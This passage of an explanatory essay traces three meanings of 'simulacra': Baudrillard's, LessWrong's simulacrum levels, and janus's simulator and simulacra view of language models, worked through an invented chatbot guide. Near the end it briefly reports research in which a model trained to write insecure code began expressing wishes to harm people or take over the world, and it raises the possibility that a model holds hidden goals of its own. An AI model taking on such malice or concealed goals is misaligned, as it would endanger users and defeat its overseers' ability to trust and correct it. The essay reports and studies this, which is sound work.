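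The third row is harder still. Zvi connects the two sides by saying that a speaker at level 2 pretends to describe reality, while a speaker at level 3 pretends to pretend. He seems to have in mind a village where everybody knows that people repeat the lion line out of loyalty, but they must still deliver it as if it were a warning that someone might believe. A villager who admits he doesn't know whether there is a lion loses face, even though nobody was relying on him for information.

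He also borrows an example from Michael Vassar, another contributor to these discussions. A court reflects justice, a corrupt judge distorts it, and a Soviet show trial hides the fact that there are no real Soviet courts. In the fourth case, trial by combat, there is no concept of justice at all. The show trial illustrates Baudrillard's third phase very well, but trial by combat is a poor example of the fourth because people who used it generally expected God to give victory to the party in the right.

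But level 3 in the lion example is about showing whose side you are on, and the show trial has little to do with that. Mara can repeat what her friends say about a lion that is really there, in which case she isn't hiding the absence of anything. Zvi had claimed that the two lists matched, but by 2023 he was saying that Baudrillard's definition misses the essential nature of level 3, which is its concern with association and coalitions.

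Chris Leong, a LessWrong member, found the same gap with an example about prayer. He had started the thread *What is meant by Simulcra Levels?* in June 2020 because he suspected that people were using the levels in different ways. In his example, people first pray in public because they believe, and then some pretend to believe because prayer brings status. At the third stage, hardly anyone believes, but people pretend that a community of believers still exists. At the fourth, prayer is a social move with its own rules, and nobody minds if the person praying obviously doesn't mean it. At Leong's third stage, as at Baudrillard's, the pretence hides an absence. Leong concluded that Zvi's level 3 was different, because Zvi's speakers sincerely identify with a group and present that loyalty as if it were a factual belief.

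### A sequence or a grid?

Hoffman and Zvi both present the levels as a sequence in which each level depends on the one below and erodes it. Mara's warning can protect her fruit tree only if the villagers generally take warnings at face value. If enough people exploit that trust, the others stop believing warnings and begin to ask whose side the speaker is on. A warning then mainly conveys the speaker's loyalty, which is level 3.

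Zvi describes level 3 as "at war with knowledge". Someone who knows that her group's slogan is false must either contradict her friends or repeat something she knows is untrue, and others can blame her for either, so it is easiest not to know. A false slogan may even signal membership better than a true one, because nobody can mistake it for an ordinary statement of fact. On Clearer Thinking, Zvi imagined followers who all say that their red-haired leader has blue hair. The leader and the followers all learn that the followers will say anything.

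On this account, level 3 can't last, because it depends on some naive people still taking the slogans literally. Everybody else keeps up appearances for them. When too few of them remain, people drop the pretence and arrive at level 4. Zvi wrote in his 2023 summary that each level tends to win "in a fight" against the one before it, until losing touch with reality does enough damage to bring people back to the facts. Hoffman had already commented under his 2019 post that the process must be cyclical on some scale, or there would be no level 1 left.

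Hoffman nevertheless had doubts about the sequence. In *Simulacra and Subjectivity*, he says it hides a resemblance between levels 1 and 3 and between levels 2 and 4. People at level 1 are absorbed in the facts, and people at level 3 in their relationships and identities, without standing back to use these things as tools. At level 2, a speaker treats other people's picture of the facts as something to manipulate, and at level 4 she treats their relationships the same way. When asked for an example of someone losing the kind of identity that holds a level 3 life together, Hoffman suggested a person whose employer forces him to retire and who then doesn't know what to do with himself.

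He also denied that level 3 is always a decayed form of level 1. Much body language never had a factual meaning to lose, because people are only trying to keep in rhythm with each other. The LessWrong writer Zack Davis gave him the related case of coordination games, where the players just need choices that fit together. For example, drivers need to use the same side of the road, but there is no truth about which side is correct for anyone to distort.

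Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his forecasts about AI, turned this resemblance into a grid in his answer to Leong's question:

| | Truth | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a simple rule | Level 1: says it if she thinks it is true | Level 3: says it if she identifies with the team that says it |
| Aims at consequences | Level 2: says it if she wants listeners to think that she believes it | Level 4: says it if she wants listeners to think that she identifies with that team |

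Each definition in the grid ends with the words "and not otherwise", so we also know when the speaker would have stayed quiet. The grid doesn't describe how communities change over time, but Kokotajlo remarked separately that they have an obvious tendency to slide from level 1 to level 2 and from level 3 to level 4. He found the slide from 2 to 3 less obvious, though somewhat plausible.

The grid makes level 4 the manipulative version of level 3. Zvi thinks this is only partly right and that it makes level 4 look far too much like ordinary scheming. But his own descriptions of level 4 don't fit together well. A reader of his 2023 summary noticed that Zvi criticised the older definitions for treating level 4 as if it had motivations and acted for logical reasons, then wrote that the typical level 4 character, the Lizard, does whatever "creates or captures power". Kokotajlo's definition is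 narrower and easier to apply.

The sequence and the grid can classify the same statement differently. Suppose an employee of Hoffman's company writes on a mortgage application, "I am Vice President of Sorting." On the grid, this is level 1, because it is the title in her contract and she would have written "sorter" if the contract had said so. In Hoffman's sequence, it is at the third stage, because the company no longer uses the title to show who manages whom and gives it out to make staff feel important.

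The employee's motive is the same on both accounts. The grid classifies her reason for writing the words, while the sequence classifies what has happened to the title. A LessWrong member called Raemon made the underlying point in Leong's thread, observing that you can't learn much about anyone's alliances from an inflated job title. He thought people had confused the gradual separation of a label from the thing it once tracked with the way people treat facts as opposed to social reality. Zvi answered that "what team you are on" was narrower than he had intended, since level 3 includes any attempt to show what a speaker supports, opposes or wants to raise in status. That definition would include more kinds of speech, but it still wouldn't cover the employee filling in a form.

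Readers therefore have trouble assigning a level to a policy rather than a remark. Ben Pace's *Facebook is Simulacra Level 3, Andreessen is Level 4* (2021) compares Facebook, which gives its managers modest titles, with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who favours generous ones because they cost so little. One commenter replied that both were doing the same thing, departing from the industry's usual titles for their own reasons. Another suggested that Facebook's modesty was a boast, since other firms would look foolish if they failed to realise how powerful a "mere" manager there was.

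The grid works better than the sequence for a single remark, because it classifies one person's reasons at one time. To use the sequence, you also have to say what is moving through the levels. A reader of Zvi's summary asked whether it was "a person, conversation, subculture, culture". In the job-title example, it is clearly the title itself. In the lion example, it could be any of the things the reader listed, and Zvi applies the levels at every scale from a single statement to a civilisation.

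### How the lower levels drop out

In *A Crisper Explanation of Simulacrum Levels*, Thane Ruthenis (2023) tries to explain why there should be these levels and no others. He starts with what a listener can learn from a remark. "There's a lion across the river" literally describes the far bank. It also suggests what the speaker believes or wants the listener to believe, and it affects how both of them look to other people. Ruthenis thinks that a working society needs all of these layers of meaning, and that it moves up a level when it discards a lower one.

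For him, the move to level 2 doesn't require anyone to lie. Two villagers may disagree about the lion, have no good way to check, and agree to disagree. Each then gathers supporters. Over the years, people become attached to their own camp's view and stop looking across the river. They listen to a remark about lions mainly to find out what the speaker believes, and they still care whether a neighbour is a sincere supporter or a fraud.

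That concern disappears at level 3, where a villager counts as loyal if her record looks loyal, whatever she privately thinks. Evidence still matters somewhat, because an old remark in favour of crossing the river can destroy her reputation. At level 4, everyone knows that these performances don't really convince anyone, and knows that the others know it too. The old remark now hurts her only if an enemy brings it up at the right moment, since people use words only to influence the contest.

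Ruthenis compares this with level 0, where there is no communication. Zvi had already illustrated that level with someone who keeps away from the river because she doesn't want to be eaten, and who doesn't care what others make of her decision. Ruthenis's own example is a person sharpening a stone, who has no need to persuade it. He thinks speakers at level 4 treat one another much as that person treats the stone.

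A level 4 speaker on Kokotajlo's grid can know whether there is a lion without letting that decide what she says, but in Ruthenis's fully level 4 society, nobody uses the information any more. He allows that one person can be at different levels in different settings, kind and truthful with her family but ruthless about politics. So a society can have a level 4 parliament and still contain many people who know the facts.

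Ruthenis's reason for stopping at four is less convincing. He argues that once people are thinking about other people's images of one another, adding another layer of thoughts about thoughts makes little practical difference. In a footnote, he mentions a possible exception, in which a policy may count as unpopular because most people wrongly think that most people oppose it. He says that this doesn't seem to happen much, but gives no evidence. Social psychologists call this kind of mistake pluralistic ignorance, and have found it in settings as ordinary as students' attitudes to drinking on campus.

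### Does the scheme add anything?

LessWrong's readers already had names for much of this before 2019. Yudkowsky had written years earlier about "belief as attire", meaning beliefs that people profess to show which group they belong to, which is close to level 3. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt had distinguished lying from bullshit. A liar misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them, while a bullshitter may say something true but hides that he doesn't care whether it is. A reader commenting on Zvi's August 2020 post thought that Frankfurt's notion of bullshit roughly covered levels 3 and 4 together.

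Another reader of that post found "social reality" and "simulacra" too vague, and tried to show that ordinary economic terms work better. His example was the advice on masks that the Centers for Disease Control, the American public health agency, gave early in the pandemic. He argued that masks were scarce and the agency didn't trust the public to leave them for health workers, so it told everyone that masks didn't help. One message for the whole country was easier than separate messages for people it trusted and people it didn't. This saved masks in the short run, but the agency lost some of the public's trust. He could explain what each side wanted and what it gave up without assigning anyone a level. A defender of the levels replied that such an analysis has to start again with every case, whereas the levels might reveal a pattern across many cases.

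The job titles offer some support for that reply. Hoffman's story explains how one practice can decay into the next, which a list of dishonest acts such as lying, wearing a belief and bullshitting doesn't do. An honest title is valuable, so people want it even without the job. Companies supply it, and employers learn to discount it. The staff still enjoy having it, so the companies keep handing it out.

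Part of the mechanism is old too. A commenter on Hoffman's post connected it with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. The law explains the move from world 1 to world 2. It explains less of what happens after everyone has noticed the problem, when people keep using a title they know is empty and gradually lose anything better to compare it with. The scheme goes furthest beyond the older ideas in these later steps.

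Hoffman, Zvi and Ruthenis support those steps with invented scenes and familiar public figures rather than data. A researcher with thirty years of personnel records could test the steps for job titles by checking whether "vice president" became a worse guide to how many people somebody supervised, and whether recruiters then began to ignore it. Zvi's claim that civilisations climb through the levels until reality brings them down would be much harder to test, because he doesn't say how long the climb should take or how an observer would recognise a civilisation that wasn't climbing.

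## janus's "Simulators": the characters and things in a model's text

The third use of "simulacra" also developed on LessWrong, but it doesn't depend on speakers' motives. An honest character and a scheming character in a chatbot's story are simulacra in the same sense. janus set out this use in "Simulators", a long essay dated 2 September 2022. The essay is about GPT. OpenAI uses that name for its own language models, but janus uses it for any model of that type that learns by predicting the next token.

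janus thought that people kept putting GPT in the wrong category. Earlier writers on the dangers of AI had mostly imagined agents, which pursue goals. They had also discussed oracles, which answer questions truthfully, genies, which carry out commands, and tools. GPT could pass for any of these for a while. With one prompt it would plan a smuggling operation step by step, as an agent might, and with another it would foil the smuggler. If someone typed in a question, GPT might answer it or simply add more questions, because both happen in real documents. It had no general preference for the truth either. A model that could produce only true statements would be bad at predicting fiction, or the posts of Twitter celebrities.

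Some experienced users described GPT as an agent that cares only about playing roles. janus objected that there is no evidence of an agent behind the roles. An agent that valued accurate prediction would try to make the text easier to predict, and would resist anyone who tried to stop it. GPT's training did not encourage such behaviour, because the model was predicting text that people had already written, and its predictions did not affect what came next. janus therefore wanted a word for "something that roleplays minus the implication that someone is behind the mask", and chose "simulator".

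janus tried the word out on GPT itself, using a list of definitions of agents, oracles, genies and tools, and let the model complete the entry for "Simulators". The completion described a system that aims only at realism but might generate agents or oracles along the way. janus accepted this and stressed a second feature, that a simulation develops over time. For a language model, each new token is one step of time.

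### Physics never fails an exam

In "Simulators", janus calls GPT the simulator and what appears in its output a simulacrum. janus compares GPT and its output to physics and a person taking a test. Two students can obey the same laws of physics while one gets a question right and the other gets it wrong. Their answers reflect what each student knows about the course material, not what the laws of physics are.

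This mattered in practice in 2022, when researchers would test GPT-3 with one prompt and report that it couldn't do the task. On janus's view, they had tested only one simulacrum, and a different prompt might produce a better one. janus mentions a user who got a correct answer by telling the model to simulate a "supersmart" version of itself, and results in which reordering the examples in a prompt raised accuracy by up to 30%.

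janus's other comparison is with the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each of them alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are, and all other cells are dead. One pattern of five live cells, the glider, reappears after four steps in the same shape, one square further along the diagonal. It seems to crawl across the grid, although the rules mention only cells and neighbours and say nothing of gliders or movement. The same rules keep a two-by-two block perfectly still. If a glider hits something and breaks up, the rules carry on as before. Similarly, a character can die or leave the story while the model continues the text.

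Neither comparison is exact. The Game of Life always produces the same next step from the same grid, while GPT produces probabilities for the next token. The grid also contains everything about its world, whereas two pages of a sea story leave out most facts about theirs, such as whether the captain is married. The model therefore has to treat the text as partial evidence about what comes next.

A more important flaw in the exam comparison is that the laws of physics contain no course material, while GPT stores a great deal of it, as janus acknowledges. janus also warns against concluding that only what the model generates has knowledge. It is safer to conclude that a poor answer may be due to the character who gives it, and doesn't by itself show what the model could produce.

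janus opens the section on simulacra by quoting Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who had argued that summer that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. Lemoine said that LaMDA was a system for generating chatbots rather than a chatbot itself, which is very close to janus's distinction. He then called it a "hive mind" made up of all the chatbots it could create. janus presents this as an example of confusion, since Lemoine treats the simulator itself as a mind.

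### What Linda doesn't know

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, had a base model, one trained only to predict text, complete a short story with two characters. Linda wants a senior job at a firm called Nexus Corp and asks her former colleague David to recommend her. She doesn't know that David has been after the same job for months. He gives her a lukewarm reference, and her chances are now slim.

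One model produced both Linda and David. If we attributed their states of mind to the model, we would have to say that it both knows and doesn't know about David's ambition, and that it both wants Linda to get the job and wants her not to. The contradiction disappears if we attribute those states to Linda and David instead.

Now suppose that the story continues and Linda tells a friend, "David has nothing to gain from this." The sentence is false in the story. A good model should still find it quite likely there, because it is what someone in Linda's position would say. It should find the same sentence much less likely if the narrator is stating the facts:

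P(sentence | story so far, Linda speaks) > P(sentence | story so far, narrator speaks)

These probabilities measure how well words fit their place in the text. A model can therefore assign a high probability to a false statement even if nothing in the model corresponds to believing it.

janus's distinction means that Linda believing something doesn't imply that the model believes it, but it doesn't show that models have no beliefs. To give Linda a mistaken belief that fits the story, the model must somehow keep track of both the facts of the story and her ignorance of them. Marks and colleagues say that completing such a story requires modelling the beliefs and desires of Linda, David and the implied author. Someone could argue that the model's record of the facts counts as a belief, and janus's distinction wouldn't settle whether it does.

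The same applies to goals. In the "prediction orthogonality thesis", janus proposes that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals, and with any degree of skill up to the model's own limit. A better model may therefore produce a more convincing bad negotiator rather than one who negotiates better than David.

### Can a thunderstorm be a simulacrum?

janus's definition doesn't require a simulacrum to be a character. In "Simulators", the word covers GPT's "output-instances", which means any text the model generates. The summary at the top speaks of "agentic and non-agentic simulacra", and janus compares the second sort to rocks, which obey the laws of physics without wanting anything. A thunderstorm in a sea story would count.

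This leaves some doubt about whether the simulacrum is the text or the thing the text describes. The story about Nexus Corp, for example, is one piece of output with two people in it. A commenter on the essay suggested that simulacra should be the things readers find in the text, mainly characters, and that the same simulacrum could appear in many texts. janus agreed and replied with a short note called "Simulacra are Things".

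According to the note, simulacra are "physically" just strings of text, but people who use the word often mean a particular character. In its example, if a simulated Eliezer Yudkowsky isn't in the next scene, the Yudkowsky simulacrum has ended, though the text goes on. janus compares simulacra to ordinary things. A person, part of a person and two people together are all things. Strictly speaking, a random collection of atoms is a thing too, but we rarely have a reason to single it out. By this standard, Linda, David, the two of them together and the lukewarm reference can all be simulacra, and which of them we name depends on what we are trying to explain.

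In the best-known academic version, *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) cite janus but use "simulacrum" more narrowly, for a character or role that a chatbot plays. Their simulator is the base model together with the sampling procedure and a suitable user interface. *Nature* published a version of the paper the same year. janus has described the paper as presenting the framework of "Simulators" again, so we shouldn't count it as independent support.

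Shanahan and colleagues add that a chatbot may have no single definite simulacrum at a given moment. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks the chatbot to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it, then gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot names something that fits all its earlier replies. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which couldn't happen if the object had been fixed at the start. They say the objects still possible are in "superposition", a term from quantum physics that here means only a probability distribution over them. The possible characters are in superposition too, and each reply rules some of them out.

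A footnote mentions that the chatbot could easily get around this by writing its object down in a monologue hidden from the user. Many assistants now write hidden reasoning before they reply, so the game is a weaker demonstration for them than for the chatbots of early 2023.

The narrower usage helps distinguish between kinds of false statements. Suppose a chatbot's training ended before Argentina won the World Cup in December 2022, and it tells a user that France are the champions. Shanahan and colleagues say it is playing a well-informed, truthful person from the period after France's 2018 win. We can partly test this by generating the reply many times. A chatbot making something up will give widely varying answers, while this one should keep saying France. A chatbot playing a liar might also be consistent, but it would have to adapt its story to what each listener already knows, so someone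 posing as different listeners could detect the lie.

### Note 23

janus quotes Baudrillard once, while explaining the choice of the word "simulation". The word refers to a "deep and inevitable idea", janus says, namely that machines can run virtually what we think of as the real, "produced from miniaturized units, from matrices, memory banks and command models". With these, the quotation continues, it can be reproduced "an indefinite number of times". Note 23 gives the source as Baudrillard's *Simulacra and Simulation*.

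The sentence is near the start of "The Precession of Simulacra", in the paragraph where Baudrillard abandons Borges's map. janus's wording matches the older English version, where Baudrillard's sentence begins "The real is produced", so "it" refers to the real. janus keeps the same subject but stops before Baudrillard concludes that this real no longer has to be rational, because nothing ideal remains to measure it against, and that it is therefore "no longer real at all" but hyperreal.

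Baudrillard's essay mentions the memory banks in a passage about "genetic miniaturization", in which a code generates reality much as genes generate an organism. janus uses the words to describe what a computer simulation does, and read that way, they fit GPT surprisingly well for something written in 1981.

The rest of Baudrillard's theory would conflict with janus's account, because Baudrillard's hyperreal has no original to diverge from. Training compares the model's prediction with the token that a person actually wrote, and that token serves as an original. janus says that a simulator that has learned the wrong laws will "systematically diverge from reality", which makes it a poor copy.

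The essay's argument does not depend on the quotation or its note. The distinction between simulator and simulacra comes in a later section and is based on the comparison with physics. janus gives other origins for the word "simulator". Futurists had already used it in writing about superintelligent machines, and it came to mind after janus had spent hours generating text with GPT, because "I was obviously running simulations".

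janus doesn't explain in the essay where the word "simulacra" comes from. janus had evidently come across Baudrillard's sentence and knew the title of his book, so Baudrillard may well have suggested the word. The link to Baudrillard is therefore documented, but the definition is janus's own. Unlike a Baudrillardian simulacrum, Linda doesn't have to help determine what counts as real.

Shanahan and colleagues call one section of their paper "Simulacra and Simulation", the title of Baudrillard's book, but their reference list doesn't include him.

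### A dispute about the word "simulation"

One forum member remarked in *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients* that nobody seemed to have disagreed with "Simulators" in nearly two years. A reader replied by naming Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, who had both criticised the essay in reviews on the site.

Habryka wrote that the core thesis of "Simulators" was wrong. To him, a simulator predicts what a system will do by working out how it changes from one moment to the next and applying that rule repeatedly. He doubted that GPT works like this inside. His best example involves a hash function, which turns a piece of text into a short code that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If a web page prints the code before the original text, a model reading from the beginning would have to reverse the code to predict the text. Simulating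 the page's writer wouldn't help, because the writer already had the text and never had to reverse the code.

Davis replied that Habryka had missed the point. He conceded that models are predictors and that janus should perhaps have picked another word. But he argued that the theorists of 2014 had not foreseen that training on text could copy intelligence from data. He also argued that the assistant people talk to is a character, and that "simulacrum" is a useful name for it.

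Other commenters took the growing text to be the simulated world. Each added token is one step of that world's time, and the model supplies the rule for the step. On this reading, janus makes almost no claim about how the model calculates the next token, which could be by imagining a writer, by cracking a code or in some way that nobody has thought of. One commenter suggested calling base models "behavioral simulators", which imitate what a process produces, as opposed to "procedural simulators", which imitate how the process works.

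Habryka answered that this saves the idea only by making the label too broad to tell us much. If adding one step after another is enough, then AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, is also a simulator. A defender pointed out that AlphaZero can't take the first twenty moves of a Magnus Carlsen game and continue in his style, because its training rewarded winning, not imitation. But a base model given half an essay by a particular person will try to continue in that person's manner.

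This reply seems right to me, and it suggests a rough way to predict what a base model will write: ask who or what probably wrote the text so far, and what they would write next. This method sometimes fails. If the text gives an enormous number followed by "its prime factors are", and whoever made the list already had the factors, we would expect the model to write them correctly, but it won't manage that.

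Films that don't exist are a harder case. The forum post *You’re not a simulation, ’cause you’re hallucinating* describes asking a model for reviews of such films, written by characters famous for their honesty. An honest person would say he had never heard of the film, but the model writes the review. The simpler account, that the model predicts which words usually follow, would have led us to expect this. A defender of janus could say that the simulacrum is whoever produces a page headed "Review", and that such pages nearly always contain one. That is plausible, but much easier to say after seeing the result.

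Habryka also listed mistakes he had seen people base on the essay. Some had claimed that a model which simulates humans can't become better than humans at a task. Others thought that making the models larger would be safe because it would only make the simulation more faithful. Neither claim follows from the essay, in which janus says that a predictor can surpass the people whose behaviour it learned from and lists several ways a powerful simulator might go wrong.

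Janus's defenders were partly to blame for the confusion. In the discussion, people noticed that LessWrong's wiki page said models had learned "the mechanics underlying our world", and one defender agreed that this was an overclaim. The page now refers more narrowly to the mechanics of the process that generated the training text.

Turner objected to how people used the term, saying he felt "irritated when people confidently make statements about 'simulacra'". He thought people learn very little from being told that GPT-4 gave an answer because it was simulating a person who would give that answer. He did credit janus with showing how badly wrong earlier speculation about agents and oracles had been. His complaint is fair when "simulacrum" is the whole explanation, but weaker when the word leads to a prediction, such as Shanahan's suggestion that repeated sampling will reproduce a sincere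 mistake but not a made-up answer.

Turner also cited an experiment in which models that learned "A is B" failed to learn "B is A". He thought an intelligent being inside the model would have made the connection. Other readers pointed out that janus never proposed such a being, and that people who know what a foreign word means often can't produce it when they need it.

janus's own review was cool. It said that the essay mostly made "obvious and uncontroversial" points and that those who found it controversial had usually misread it. janus added that if it turned out to be their most important contribution, they would have "failed abysmally".

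### After the base model

"Simulators" appeared about three months before ChatGPT. janus had base models in mind and listed further training among the open questions. That training now includes extensive reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a person or another program scores them, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. janus argued that GPT had no reason to care about the effects of its output because its training never involved scoring that output. Reinforcement learning undercuts this argument because it does involve such scoring. Shanahan and colleagues also wrote mainly about base models, and warned that after such training the distinction between simulator and simulacra "may start to break down".

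Marks and colleagues think much of it still holds. In their account, a base model learns to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mainly deal with. Marks and colleagues cite both janus and Shanahan and do not claim the idea is original.

The most interesting evidence for the character account is a strange experimental result. After researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, it began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. On the character account, training teaches the habit and also makes the Assistant more like someone who would sabotage code, and such a person may well be malicious in other ways. If that is right, explicitly asking for insecure code during training should prevent the problem, because someone who writes it on request is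 only following instructions. Researchers tried this, and the broader malice did not develop.

Some evidence also comes from inside the models. Researchers have found patterns of activity that occur when a model reads about sycophantic or secretive people. When they artificially strengthened one of these patterns, the Assistant showed the corresponding trait. The model therefore appears to use some of the same internal mechanisms for the Assistant as for people in its training text. This goes well beyond what janus claimed, and it is the kind of explanation that Turner found missing.

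Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. The model might, for example, have acquired goals of its own that don't belong to the Assistant. In *The persona selection model*, a shorter version for general readers, Anthropic says that the amount of later training grew substantially in 2025 and that the company expects this growth to continue. Anthropic worries that this may make assistants less like characters.

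The vocabulary has also changed. Anthropic writes, "We call these simulated characters personas", and compares them to Hamlet, whose psychology we can discuss although he isn't real. Joon Sung Park and colleagues used "simulacra" in the titles of two papers, "Social Simulacra" (2022) and "Generative Agents: Interactive Simulacra of Human Behavior" (2023). *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites both but uses "personas" in its title. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) cites "Generative Agents" and Shanahan's paper, and it also uses "persona" in its title. These titles suggest that researchers now tend to prefer "persona" or "character" for a simulated person, though a few titles can't establish how common each term is.

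"Persona" is narrower than janus's "simulacrum", which also covers things that have no persona, such as a thunderstorm. But it can refer to something more lasting. The Yudkowsky simulacrum ended when he dropped out of the scene, whereas Anthropic's Assistant is a character shaped by training that appears across many conversations. A writer who replaces "simulacrum" with "persona" may therefore be making a claim about what the model has learned as well as what is in the text.

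The 2026 forum post *LLMs roleplay characters* introduces readers to the ideas in "Simulators" under their new name, the persona selection model, and still recommends the older essay to those who want to know more.

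## One chatbot reply described in all three senses

In this invented example, a company that sells outdoor equipment runs a chatbot on its website. A hidden prompt describes the chatbot as Ida, a careful wilderness guide who has worked on one river for twenty years. A user asks whether to cross the river, and the chatbot replies, "There's a lion across the river." The chatbot has no camera and no access to the user's location.

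### Careful Ida and reckless Ida

In the language-model sense, Ida is a simulacrum because she is a character in the generated text. In janus's broader usage, the lion and the river are simulacra too. The simulator is the model, run repeatedly to generate the text one token at a time.

Suppose the company changes "careful" to "reckless" in the prompt. Nobody retrains the model, so the simulator stays the same, but the probabilities of its replies change:

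P(lion warning | careful guide, question) > P(lion warning | reckless guide, question)

A reckless Ida is more likely to write that the water is only knee-deep. She might still write "There's a lion across the river" and add "so bring a camera". Both guides would have used the same six words, so we couldn't tell from those words alone which simulacrum we were reading.

The prompt doesn't fix the character permanently, either. Shanahan and colleagues point out that the prompt's description of the character is necessarily brief, and that the conversation extends or overwrites it. They compare a chatbot to an improvising actor rather than one who has studied a part. If the user spends ten messages joking about lions, careful Ida may become a comedian even if no one asks for that change.

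According to Shanahan and colleagues, a chatbot's reckless or abusive behaviour shows which characters the model can produce, but it doesn't reveal what the model is really like, because a base model has no "true authentic voice". On their view, reckless Ida is no more the model's true voice than careful Ida is.

### Whose motive?

A statement's simulacrum level depends on why the speaker made it, so we need to know who is speaking. It could be the company, the trained assistant or Ida.

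If the prompt says Ida saw a lion on the far bank this morning, her warning is at level 1. If it says there is no lion, but the current is dangerous and she thinks a lion will frighten people more than water does, her warning is at level 2. The original prompt says neither, so her motive is undetermined. If we asked her why she gave the warning and regenerated the answer several times, we might get several different motives.

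With Ida, we can run LessWrong's test of what would make a speaker say the opposite. We could write three prompts, one with a lion, one without, and one with no lion but a dangerous current she wants to keep people out of, then generate a hundred replies to each. If Ida mentions a lion only in reply to the first prompt, she behaves like a speaker at level 1. If she also mentions one in reply to the third, she behaves like a speaker at level 2.

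Even this test could mislead us, because a truthful character can produce false statements. *You’re not a simulation, ’cause you’re hallucinating* gives the example of honest characters who reviewed films that don't exist. If Ida mentions a lion when the prompt has none, the reason may be that wilderness guides in stories often mention lions.

The trained assistant is a harder case, since it isn't clear how much of it remains while the chatbot plays Ida. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the default assistant character to a direction in a model's internal activity. Deliberate prompting can push the model away from the assistant end of that direction, and some ordinary conversations make it drift away too.

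If the assistant is still in charge, it may mention the lion because its instructions say to play a guide. New instructions would change the reply, and so should any sign that the user is standing beside a real river. A good assistant would then drop the role and explain that it can't see the far bank. But if both sides know this is a game, none of the four levels fits the assistant very well. A novelist who writes "There's a lion across the river" isn't reporting a lion, trying to make anyone believe in one, or showing which group she belongs to.

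Some writers deny that the model could have a motive here. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a reply to Hicks and colleagues' claim that ChatGPT produces bullshit, argues that a language model lacks beliefs and goals and so "is not a norm-bound speaker". Shanahan and colleagues likewise say that a chatbot can't literally deceive anyone or assert a falsehood in good faith, though it can play characters who do.

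The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, is more willing to say that the user is talking to someone. He argues that we talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, and that each is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, distinct from the abstract model. If he is right, this conversation has a participant with something like a motive, but it would take a further argument to show that the motive is Ida's.

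The people at the company have ordinary motives, and *A Crisper Explanation of Simulacrum Levels* counts anything from a person to a nation as an "agent", so the company qualifies too. But its reasons concern Ida as a whole, and nobody there had a reason to tell this user about a lion that afternoon. The company may have noticed that frightened hikers buy more flares, which would put her warnings at level 2. Or it may want a rugged guide because every serious outdoor brand has one, which is closer to level 3.

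Responsibility for a chatbot's reply is easier to decide than its simulacrum level, which depends on the speaker's motive. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong information its chatbot had given a customer about fares, without needing to find a motive for the chatbot's statement. The level can also differ by speaker. Ida can be at level 1 in her story while the company that commissioned her is at level 2.

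### What ties the sentence to a lion?

Baudrillard's sense concerns how the reply relates to actual lions, and in the invented case it hardly does. The model learned from text by people who had met lions, and from much more by people who had only read about them, but it has no information from the far bank, so if a lion is there, the reply is true by luck.

Now suppose rangers have put tracking collars on the local lions, and the company adds the readings to the prompt. Ida is the same character and gives the same reply, but a particular lion is now part of the reason for it. So we can't tell whether her statements depend on the world just from knowing that she is a simulacrum in the language-model sense.

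Even without the collars, the reply isn't yet a good example of what Baudrillard was describing, because the user can check it by looking across the river or asking a ranger. Even a false reply would leave the ordinary difference between a real lion and an imaginary one intact.

Baudrillard makes his claim about a whole system of signs rather than a single reply. He says that if God can be reduced to the signs of faith, "the whole system" becomes "a gigantic simulacrum", which is "not unreal" but whose signs are exchanged only for one another and never for the real. Alan Shapiro, in *Hypermodernism, Hyperreality, Posthumanism*, also reads him as describing a whole media culture, with no place outside simulation from which to observe it. Our user does have such a place, since the riverbank is outside the simulation.

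A longer story would come closer to Baudrillard's sense. Thousands of hikers consult chatbots like Ida, which mention lions because guides in stories do. The hikers post about the lions they think they avoided. The park has never had a lion, but its managers notice that visitors keep asking, so they name the far side Lion Bank, close the path and put up a sign with a lion on it. Insurers raise the park's premiums. Developers train new models on the hikers' posts and the park's website, and the new guides mention lions even more often.

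By this stage, a ranger who says there are no lions is contradicting her own employer's sign. The closed path and the higher premiums are real, which is the sort of thing Baudrillard means by "not unreal". No single reply produced this situation. To find out whether anything like it had happened, we would have to follow the posts, the sign and the training data over several years.

### The three senses side by side

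| | Baudrillard | LessWrong's levels | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the word name? | A sign, image or model at work in a society | With a number, a motive for saying something | A character or other thing in generated text |
| What is it opposed to? | A reality that signs answer to | Literal description, which is level 1 | The simulator |
| Must it have an original? | No, though some do | The question doesn't arise | No, though some do |
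| Does it carry blame? | It usually criticises a social order, not a speaker | Often, above level 1 | No |
| Does it come in degrees? | It has phases and orders, which are kinds, not amounts | It has four numbered levels, and a remark can work on several | Not by definition |

LessWrong's scale includes literal description as level 1, even though the higher levels are departures from it. Every statement therefore has at least one level, so saying that a warning has "a simulacrum level" doesn't criticise it.

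The last column has "Not by definition" because Ida either is or isn't a character in the text, but researchers do grade how fully a model takes on a role. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) includes instructions for scoring replies from 0 to 3. If the model responds as itself with no trace of the role, the reply gets 0 if it refuses to answer and 1 if it tries to. It gets 2 if the model still identifies as an AI but has some of the role's features, and 3 if the model plays the role fully.

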